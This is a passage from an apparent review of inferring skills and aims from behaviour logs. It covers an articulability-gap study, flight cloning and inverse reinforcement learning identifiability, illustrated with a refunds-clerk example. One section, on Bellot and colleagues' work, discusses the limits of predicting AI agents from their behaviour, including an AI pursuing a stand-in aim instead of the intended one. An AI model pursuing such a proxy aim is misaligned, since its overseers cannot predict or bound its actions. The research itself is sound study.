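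- A language model with 8 billion parameters learns directly from the texts and the judgments. In some versions it also receives the scores from the programs and criteria.

Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, the programs scored 0.609, adding written criteria raised this to 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria together therefore beat guessing by 0.165, which is 57% of the trained model's 0.292 advantage. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the *articulability gap*.

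The paper's scores allow this comparison for 28 tasks. The table gives the median share for each field and the share for the task where written criteria and programs did worst.

| Field | Tasks | Median share recovered by criteria and programs | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% |
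| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27% |
| Academic peer review | 3 | 61% | 58% |

The paper groups humour with creative writing and peer review as fields where only 61% to 85% of the preference can be put into words, but also calls humour highly articulable. Both descriptions fit humour's median of 85%, which is at the top of that range and level with the threshold for the other fields. The result also varies a lot between humour tasks. Written criteria and programs recovered 96% of the trained model's advantage in predicting which jokes moderators would remove from one forum, but only 68% across five other humour forums.

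Even a high share doesn't mean that anyone has explained the jokes. One of the strongest criteria for predicting votes on jokes was "virality/shareability". A language model that scores a joke on this criterion is more or less predicting its popularity from what it learned about jokes in training. Much of the knowledge needed to apply the criterion is not in its wording. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on the person or model reading the criteria.

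The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment (rank correlation 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Written criteria worked best for selections by editors and juries, and worst for votes by large groups. In peer review, for example, they recovered 64% of the advantage in predicting which papers a conference would highlight, but 58% in predicting how often other researchers would cite a paper. This pattern is consistent with the gap containing collective tacit knowledge. But editors and juries may have to defend their choices, which gives them a reason to choose on grounds they can state. The correlation doesn't separate this effect from that of the number of people judging.

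Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it, though they tried to rule out other explanations. For the WritingPrompts stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that further criteria would raise it only to about 0.668. Using better language models as judges would also add little. However, the study did not have experts in each field write criteria, and they might have thought of something that the automated search missed.

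The trained model may also have learned accidental patterns, such as when a joke was posted. The researchers tested this by removing from its predictions everything that a list of suspect features could explain. On the stories its score fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 for written criteria. On joke votes it fell from 0.747 to 0.641, below the 0.721 for written criteria. In ten of the 13 tasks tested, the corrected score was no longer above the score for criteria. The correction is deliberately strict, because it also removes real quality that happens to go with a suspect feature. For instance, a longer story may also be a better one. After the correction, the evidence for a gap between the model and written criteria is still strong for stories and citations, but the size of the gap is uncertain in most other tasks.

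In those two cases, a record of people's choices contained information that a long list of written criteria did not. When the trained model and the criteria selected different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. For stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

### Performing a skill and knowing what it is for

A program can acquire skill from a log without learning what the skill is for. The flight clones' rules linked instrument readings to control movements but did not represent the height or heading the pilot was trying to reach. Bain and Sammut blame this for the clones' failures in new situations, because a clone that doesn't represent its goal can't search for another way to achieve it.

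Later researchers added goals. Bain and Sammut describe a method by Stirling in which an expert first rates how strongly each control affects each goal, from 0 to 1. An expert might say that one control affects height by 0.8 and speed by 0.1. A program then uses these ratings to choose a control when something is off target, including when another control has failed. People can often give such ratings even if they can't describe the timing of their own movements, so the ratings can supply information that the log lacks. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had a program learn both the goal settings and the control skill needed to reach them, which it could then reuse on a route with new manoeuvres.

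Goals of this sort make a clone more adaptable, but they specify only heights and headings. The pilots turned back towards the runway because the experimenters had told them to, but someone practising for a licence or taking aerial photographs might fly the same route with the same movements.

The tutoring study's standard of success also had to come from outside the log. An earlier definition of a useful reply did not explicitly penalise tutors for giving away the answer. Cho and colleagues added a sentence saying that useful replies help children to correct themselves. That seems a sensible view of what tutoring is for, but a parent who mainly wants the homework finished might disagree.

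The same question applies to the refunds clerk's skill at spotting staged damage. With enough photographs and decisions to learn from, a program might pick up this skill better than any written instructions could teach it. The shop could then use the skill to refuse claims, send doubtful ones to a supervisor, or decide which loyal customers to forgive.

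## How many different aims fit the same behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to recover the clerk's aim from the log, so that a program can also handle claims unlike any recorded there. We assume for now that the clerk always does whatever serves the aim best. Real people make mistakes, which makes the aim harder to recover, but even a perfect clerk's behaviour fits many aims.

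Any behaviour is consistent with having no aim at all. If every action in every situation scores zero, all policies earn the same total, so whatever a clerk does is as good as anything else. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the earliest papers on the method, found that a large set of reward functions can make the observed policy the best one. It suggested choosing a reward function under which that policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb that can fail, because a clerk's actual aim may make two options almost equally good.

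### Following the rule or keeping good customers?

Suppose the log contains 1,000 claims. In 900 of them, a regular customer with a clean record wrote within 30 days of delivery, and the clerk approved the claim. In the other 100, a customer with a history of false claims wrote after the 30-day deadline, and the clerk refused. The clerk may have been following the shop's written rule, or trying to keep good customers and discourage bad ones, and either aim fits all 1,000 decisions.

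Then a customer of eight years writes on day 33 about a lamp that never worked. A clerk who follows the rule would refuse the claim, and one who wants to keep good customers would approve it. Nothing in the log favours either answer, and another 10,000 claims of the same two kinds wouldn't help. The program's decision will depend on the engineer's choices, such as whether the candidate reward functions include the customer's history.

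A few late claims from good customers would settle this case, and an engineer could also ask the clerk about one. But suppose the log already covers every situation that can arise and is long enough to show the clerk's exact policy. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

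### Points that cancel out

Some of this ambiguity is only a matter of units. Doubling every score doubles every policy's total, so the best policy is still the best. Adding one point to every score also doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the clerk can't make a run longer or shorter.

A less obvious change, called *shaping*, adds or subtracts points whenever the clerk moves from one situation to another. The engineer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Long tasks usually count later points for less, so let γ be a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. A point earned one step later is worth γ, and two steps later γ². Shaping then adds this amount to the score for each step:

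γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The argument takes only a few lines. In a run through situations s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the added points total

(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + γ²(γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)) + …

The γΦ(s₂) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₂) from the next, and the same happens at every later step. If a closed claim has a potential of zero, everything cancels except −Φ(s₁). The same is true in a task that never ends if γ is below 1, because the last term shrinks towards zero. The clerk doesn't choose the starting situation, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

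For example, if γ is 1 and the potential is 5 when a photograph is open on the screen and 0 otherwise, the clerk gains 5 points by opening a photograph and loses 5 by closing it. An engineer could conclude that the clerk loves opening photographs and hates closing them. This conclusion would fit the clerk's behaviour exactly as well as a reward function that ignores photographs.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the best policy in some *environment*, meaning the facts about what each action leads to and how often. In a particular shop, though, many such changes may make no difference.

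### When does the ambiguity start to matter?

Suppose 90% of customers end up happy after an approval and 20% after a refusal. One possible clerk wants happy customers and scores 10 points for each, so an approval is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average and a refusal is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Another possible clerk doesn't care how customers feel but enjoys saying yes, and scores 9 points for approving and 2 for refusing. Both clerks expect 9 points from approving and 2 from refusing, so they act identically and nobody can use this shop's logs to tell them apart.

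The shop then starts paying refunds in vouchers that expire within a week and sending a free repair kit with every refusal. Now 10% of customers are happy after an approval and 30% after a refusal. For the clerk who wants happy customers, approving a claim is now worth 1 point and refusing it 3, so this clerk starts refusing claims. The clerk who enjoys saying yes keeps approving them, because approving is still worth 9 points and refusing 2.

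These two reward functions are related by something very close to shaping. Ordinary shaping, with a potential of 10 for a happy customer, would award the 10 points when the customer became happy. This doesn't change which decisions are best in any shop, because the points depend on what actually happens. The clerk who enjoys saying yes instead gets the average of those points for the decision itself. That average is calculated under the old odds and stays the same when the odds change.

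*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from a series of their decisions. Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. A self-driving car that learned its reward function from city driving might do well in the city but fail on country roads, where traffic behaves differently.

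An engineer may not need to resolve the ambiguity if the environment stays the same. One project successfully applied inverse reinforcement learning to taxi journeys in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust say it worked because turning left on a road network reliably takes a driver to the same place, and because the researchers only wanted to match the drivers' routes, not predict what they would do if conditions changed. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare what each kind of data leaves uncertain about the reward function with what each use of that function requires.

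### How large is the set of aims that fit?

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out the complete set of aims that fit the same behaviour under a standard model. In this model, a person earns reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, so the best policy gives every action some probability, and better actions get higher probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula for these probabilities by assuming that people always choose the best action but respond to small influences that the observer can't see.

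The reward functions that fit a policy π are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the situations that may follow)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for variety, and v(s) is the total the person expects to receive from situation s onwards. Any choice of numbers for v gives a reward function that fits the policy perfectly. The person's behaviour provides no evidence about which v is right, because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to.

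With 1,000 situations and three possible actions in each, there are 3,000 scores to find. The policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward function λ log π(a | s), which scores an action more highly the more often the clerk takes it. Under this reward function, the clerk's aim is to act as the clerk already does. A program that pursued this aim would be a clone of the clerk, and would keep the clerk's old habits however much the shop changed.

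### Watching the same person under different conditions

An engineer could tell the clerk who wants happy customers from the one who enjoys saying yes by using a log that covers the periods before and after the switch to vouchers. The two clerks do the same thing until the switch, but then one refuses claims that the other approves.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person pursues the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, their behaviour determines that function except for a constant added to every score. Observing two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can also be enough. Each environment has its own unknown v, but both must produce the same scores. With 1,000 situations and three actions, this gives 3,000 equations for 2,000 unknown numbers. If enough of the equations are independent, only the constant remains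 unknown.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to check this requirement by calculation. The engineer builds a table of numbers from the probabilities of each action's outcomes in both environments and the discount factors. The table's *rank* is the number of independent columns. With n situations, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 situations and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires.

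Identifying the reward function is harder in real environments, because they often contain things that change regardless of what the person does, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable depends only on its own past, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function. Suppose the clerk earns 50 extra points for every day in December. The clerk can't change when December comes, so these points affect no decision, and a clerk who lost 50 points a day instead would handle claims in the same way. This ambiguity is harmless until somebody gains control over the variable. For example, a program given the job of choosing the date of the annual sale would need to know whether the clerk likes or dislikes the week of the sale.

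An engineer can still predict behaviour without identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where a random wind pushes the traveller one square at each step. Four experts pursued the same reward function, each with a different mix of wind directions. The method didn't recover the true reward function, and more experts wouldn't have helped, but the function it found produced the right policy under a new mix of winds. Another simulation modelled a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied for reasons outside its control. The table's rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward function, yet the engineer could predict the firm's choices when productivity became much more volatile.

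The simulations also used exact probabilities, which an engineer with a real log has to estimate. If the vouchers had reduced the share of happy customers after an approval only from 90% to 89%, the two possible clerks would still have acted almost identically, and small errors in the estimates could have hidden the difference. Cao and colleagues note that the two environments must differ clearly, not just enough to pass the mathematical test. The clerk must also have the same aim in both periods. If the vouchers made the clerk resent the shop, comparing the periods would be misleading.

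Changing someone's colleagues can serve the same purpose as changing their environment. A clerk who takes over difficult claims from a colleague may enjoy such work or may want to help. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each person's reward as what they want for themselves plus λ times the average of what their colleagues want. λ measures concern for others, and is 0 for a purely selfish person, 1 for someone who cares about others as much as themselves, and negative for someone who wants others to do badly.

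If each person works in two groups that differ enough to pass a similar rank test, the engineer can recover what everyone wants for themselves, up to a constant. In the best case, one additional person and three different groups are enough. Staff rotas could provide this variation at no extra cost. But the model assumes that colleagues know each other's preferences and that each person is equally kind to everyone, and few offices would meet these assumptions.

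### Can assumptions settle it instead?

An engineer who has only one environment must assume something about the aim. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simple example that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. They consider people whose aims change over time, and look for the reward function that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes, or the one built from the fewest basic features. It is reasonable for a scientist to prefer simple explanations, but a person's real aims may be complicated.

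Knowing which features the reward depends on can make it much easier to recover. In Rolland and colleagues' model of the firm, the reward depended only on sales, remaining capital and new investment. Given those three features, the method recovered their weights exactly, even though the firm still couldn't control productivity. This result relied on a complete list of features, which nobody has for the refunds clerk.

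Another approach assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action. Rawat and Rust describe a test by Fu and colleagues, who trained one network to represent the reward and another to absorb the effects of shaping. Their simulated four-legged "ant" learned a new way to crawl after they disabled two of its legs, while an ant trained with an older method that doesn't separate the two failed completely. The mathematical guarantee requires that an action taken in a given situation always has the same result. In the refunds example, assuming that the reward depends only on the situation would favour the explanation that the clerk wants happy customers, because enjoying saying yes is a reward for an action. If the clerk simply enjoyed saying yes, the engineer would get the wrong answer.

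Economists often assume they know the score for one action in every situation. One study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, set the score for stopping at zero. An engineer who also knows the discount factor and the odds can calculate all the other scores from this *anchor*. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor will still fit the recorded behaviour perfectly, but may mispredict behaviour after a change.

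### What if the clerk hasn't heard about the vouchers?

A clerk who wants happy customers but doesn't know that refunds now come as vouchers will keep approving claims. To the engineer, this clerk looks exactly like one who enjoys saying yes. All the results on changing environments so far assume that the person knows what their actions lead to. If the engineer doesn't know what the clerk believes, they can mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in aims.

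The same thing can happen with a single decision. When the clerk approved the £40 claim with a 20% chance of being genuine, the engineer concluded that w, the cost of losing an honest customer, was more than £160. That assumed the clerk believed the fraud software. If p is the chance the clerk would put on the claim being genuine, approving is the better choice when w is more than

£40 × (1 − p) / p

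A clerk who thinks the software is too suspicious, and puts the chance at 50%, need only value the customer at £40 or more to approve. The approval is evidence about p and w together, but not about either alone.

Rawat and Rust explain that, without further assumptions, behaviour doesn't determine both a person's rewards and their beliefs. The usual assumption is *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds. An engineer can then estimate the odds from the log and treat them as the person's beliefs. Many recent methods of inverse reinforcement learning skip this estimate and learn directly from recorded sequences of situations and actions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, although they don't specify beliefs explicitly.

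If the engineer already knows what people want, they can use behaviour to infer what people believe. The review cites a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. A server wants to win the game, so the researchers could score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they inferred how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players' choices weren't the best available.

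*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a known aim contains n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of situations and m is the number of actions available in each. With 10 situations and four actions, this is 20 bits, equivalent to the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions.

In the refunds office, the engineer doesn't know how much the clerk cares about losing a customer or how far the clerk trusts the software. It would be safer to assume the clerk has rational expectations about things they see every day, such as whether customers complain after a refusal, than about things they never hear about, such as whether a refused customer shops elsewhere a year later.

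### Can an observer still rule some actions out?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine what an observer can predict about an agent without knowing its exact beliefs. They want to predict AI systems, but their theorem applies to any agent that chooses the action it believes will have the best result. In addition to what a behavioural log provides, their observer knows the agent's aim and has records of how often each action succeeded. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the true effects of its actions in the recorded environment.

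In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. Doctors now want to use the AI on patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two models of the world that the AI might have.

| Patient type | Recorded blood pressure | Recorded success: A / B | Level 1, first model: A / B | Level 1, other model: A / B |
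|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit all the recorded data. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions differ only for the other 60% of patients, whom nobody has observed at that level. An AI that believes the first model will choose B, because it expects B to help 80% of patients and A only 20%. An AI that believes the second will choose A, because it expects 80% to recover with A and 40% with B. Both want patients to recover, but the observer can't tell which of the two AIs they are observing.

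Bellot and colleagues calculate how much better each treatment could be than the other in a model that fits the data. Among all patients, 40% had level-1 blood pressure and recovered with B, and 20% had level-1 blood pressure and recovered with A. In the worst case for B, all the unobserved patients would recover with A and none with B. B then scores 0.4 and A scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so B is behind by 0.4. In the worst case for A, the reverse is true, so A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which puts A behind by 0.8. Since either treatment could be better, the observer can't rule out either choice.

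The observer can rule out A if B would still be better in B's worst case. For this example, that happens when

P(level 1 and success with B) + P(level 1 and failure with A) > 1

In the recorded data, the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose 80% of patients already had level-1 blood pressure. Of all patients, 70% had that level and recovered with B, while 60% had it and failed to recover with A, so the sum is 1.3. B would score at least 0.7, and A at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so an AI whose aim is recovery won't choose A. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only when more than half of all patients were already at level 1. A prediction is therefore most secure when the change gives every patient a condition that was already common.

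Records from more environments can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of recorded behaviour can rule out any action. They also show that behaviour can't establish whether an agent intends to be fair, in the sense of believing that a decision would turn out equally well if the person belonged to a different group. Any record of behaviour is consistent both with this belief and with a very different one.

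The bounds are weaker when the observer is unsure of the AI's aim. The AI might be pursuing a stand-in for recovery, such as its own idea of how the disease is progressing. Suppose at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes under the stand-in. B could then be behind by as much as 0.64 instead of 0.4, and A by as much as 0.82 instead of 0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, either treatment could be behind by the maximum of 1, so the records put no limit on what the AI might do.

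## How can a mistake be told from a preference?

A refunds clerk who wants to treat customers well may still refuse an honest claim because they are tired, rushed or have misread a rule. An engineer who assumes the clerk always picks the best action will conclude the clerk wanted to refuse it. To avoid this, the engineer needs a model of the clerk's behaviour that allows for mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three models that most methods use. One assumes perfect choices, and another is the model from the previous section in which people get a bonus for variety. The third is *Boltzmann rationality*, where the probability of an action is proportional to

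exp(β × value)

Here exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. The value of an action is the total points the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If approving a claim is worth 2 points more than refusing it, a clerk with β = 0 approves half the time, one with β = 1 approves 88% of the time, and one with β = 3 almost always approves. Mistakes also become rarer as the difference in value grows. With β = 1, the clerk makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the difference is 2 points, but only 0.7% of the time when it is 5.

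The engineer uses the formula in reverse. If the clerk approves nine out of ten similar claims, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value must be ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference is 2.2 points if β is 1, and 1.1 points if β is 2. The engineer can't tell from the log which β is right, but a wrong β multiplies every difference by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds only if the clerk has the same β for every claim. If the clerk is careful with expensive claims and careless with cheap ones, the engineer will underestimate how much the clerk cares about the cheap ones.

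### When the same mistake keeps happening

The formula treats mistakes as random, so under it the action a person takes most often must be the best one for their aim. This assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake every time.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which loses her 1 point because it is tedious, or relax, which loses her nothing. Finishing the paper earns her R points, less a tiny amount for each day she delays. Alice writes it on the ninth day, whereas a perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all.

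*Hyperbolic discounting* could explain the delay. It means that a cost or reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full size. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 points to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. The next day she does the same sum and puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, so she works, because 0.25 points is better than nothing.

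Steinhardt and Evans tried two ways of inferring R from Alice's behaviour. The first assumed that she chose the best action apart from random noise. After six days of procrastination, it gave a very high probability that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate of R only returned to about where it had started, because the method explained the whole sequence as noise. The second method allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never gave a high probability that Alice didn't care.

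Checking a program's predictions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong preference. If someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve something important on day 100, a program that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly identifies the goal could predict less accurately if it gets a few details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a program that infers goals from keystrokes, the kind of data Meta collected. If an employee keeps forgetting a password, the program might infer that the employee likes resetting it.

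Engineers can build known weaknesses in decision-making into the behavioural model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the choices of AI models, allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and occasional lapses. Each added weakness gives the engineer another way to explain an action as a mistake, and with enough of them the engineer could explain any action that way.

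### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an extreme version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the behavioural model a *planner*, a rule that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. They assume that the engineer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always put out the observed policy.

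Watching a person in a second environment doesn't help here, though it can narrow down the aims of someone who is perfectly rational. The engineer already knows what the person would do in that environment, and a suitable planner can explain that behaviour too.

Suppose all the customers are honest, but some send a clear photograph with their claim and others send a blurred one. The clerk approves the claims with clear photographs and refuses the rest. In fact, the clerk wants to approve them all, but has misread the shop's rule about photographs. The table shows this explanation and four others that fit the clerk's decisions equally well. The last column shows what a program would do if it chose the highest-scoring actions without making mistakes.

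| Explanation | Clear photo: score for approving / refusing | Blurred photo: score for approving / refusing | How the clerk chooses | What the program would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher score, but always refuses blurred photos | Approve both |
| Indifferent planner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Approves clear photos and refuses blurred ones, whatever the scores | Anything |
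| Greedy planner | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher score | Copy the clerk |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lower score | Refuse clear, approve blurred |
| Misread rule, reversed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower score, but always refuses blurred photos | Refuse both |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations *degenerate*, because an engineer can construct them from any policy without learning anything about the person. "Greedy" here means considering only the points for the next action. Under the greedy explanation, the clerk wanted to do exactly what the clerk did, and so made no mistakes. Under the anti-greedy explanation, the clerk got everything wrong.

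Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the number of points a program loses by not following the best policy for the true reward function. If any reward function could be the true one, then any program's regret could be at least half the largest possible. Suppose each claim in the example is scored from −1 to 1. A program that approves both claims could score −2 when the best policy would have scored 2, a regret of 4. A program that tosses a coin for each claim scores 0 on average, so its regret is at most 2. No program can guarantee less, so even an engineer with perfect knowledge of the clerk's behaviour can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin.

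### Why not pick the simplest explanation?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then argue as follows:

1. Take any planner and reward function that together produce the clerk's policy, including the true ones.
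2. One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, produces the policy.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation. For the greedy one, it is "give 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then pick the higher score".
4. The degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the one in step 1, however simple that was.

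Reversing an explanation is also easy, because it takes only two minus signs, one in front of the planner and one in front of the reward function. The clerk's true aim and its exact opposite are therefore about equally complex.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function, and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, where the operations in the argument add no more than a small length, c. This restriction seems fair, because each operation takes about a line in ordinary languages, and a designer would need to know the true explanation already to give it a one-character name.

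A more serious difficulty is that even a small c can matter. A standard way of turning Occam's razor into probabilities halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the reversed explanation is about 1,000 times less likely than the original. Simplicity could then rule out the idea that the clerk wants the opposite of what we suppose. It could also rule out the degenerate explanations if the true planner and reward function happened to give the shortest description of the clerk's behaviour.

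The argument therefore depends on whether the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, partly because a full account of a person's biases contains many numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay, but specifying how much of each payment was a mistake takes further information.

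People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices between certain gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the answer depends on who is judging and what they have just heard, it can't come from the behaviour alone. The conjecture seems plausible to that extent, because calling an action a mistake doesn't help predict it, so the shortest description of the behaviour can omit the label.

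Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate explanations are still among the simplest when simplicity takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

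### What has to come from outside the log

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the engineer has to add a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Such an assumption cannot be learned from observing behaviour. One example is "Refusing an honest customer because of a misread rule is a mistake." *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, makes the broader assumption that people have true preferences, which their stated preferences may not reflect because of bias.

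A normative assumption can also concern how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. She was after the money if she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, and she meant to flatter him if she judged from his confidence that she would probably lose but called anyway. A log that records only the call doesn't show which calculation she made. Even an engineer who could inspect her reasoning would have to assume what each step meant.

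### How accurate must the behavioural model be?

Even an engineer's sensible assumptions will be wrong in some details. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much such errors can distort the inferred aim. They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

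They prove that if the engineer gets the discount factor γ even slightly wrong, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. Suppose the clerk can settle a claim at once for no points, or ask for a photograph and settle it at the next step. The log shows the clerk asking. The engineer assumes γ is 0.99, but the clerk's real γ is 0.98. The engineer might infer a reward function that takes away 985 points for asking and gives 1,000 for settling afterwards. This fits the engineer's assumption, because −985 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 5, so asking is better than settling at once. But with the clerk's real discount factor, asking is worth −985 + 0.98 × 1,000 = −5, so the clerk would have served the inferred aim better by settling at once.

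A smaller error in γ can cause the same reversal if the scores are larger. For example, if the clerk's γ is 0.989, the reversal happens with −9,895 and 10,000 points.

Skalse and Abate prove that being slightly wrong about what actions lead to has the same effect. The clerk who wants happy customers and the one who enjoys saying yes acted alike until the switch to vouchers changed the odds. Two reward functions can likewise fit the clerk's behaviour equally well under one set of odds but rank policies very differently under slightly different odds.

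Small errors in the recorded policy can matter too. With β = 1, a clerk who values approval 0.01 points above refusal approves 50.25% of claims, and one who values it 0.01 points below approves 49.75%. The two clerks have opposite aims, but telling them apart would take tens of thousands of claims. Requiring larger scores doesn't solve this, because an engineer can add large amounts that cancel out, as in shaping, and leave the 0.01-point difference unchanged.

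These are worst cases. A single bad pair of reward functions can break the guarantee, even if most pairs cause no trouble. An engineer could rule out scores like −985 and 1,000 for such a minor choice, and Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidates might help. But the true aim must still be among the remaining candidates.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an error in the engineer's model of a person, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. In their example, actions can take any value in a range, and the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in tiny ranges around the actions that happen to be in the log. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to depart from the model just around the logged actions.

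They also prove that under certain conditions the error in the inferred reward function is limited:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The squared error measures how far the numbers that define the inferred reward function are from the true ones. The model error is the average extra logarithmic penalty for predicting the person's actions with the engineer's model instead of the person's true probabilities. The value c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the numbers move away from the best ones. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared error.

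One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. Another, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action can't become less likely and then more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

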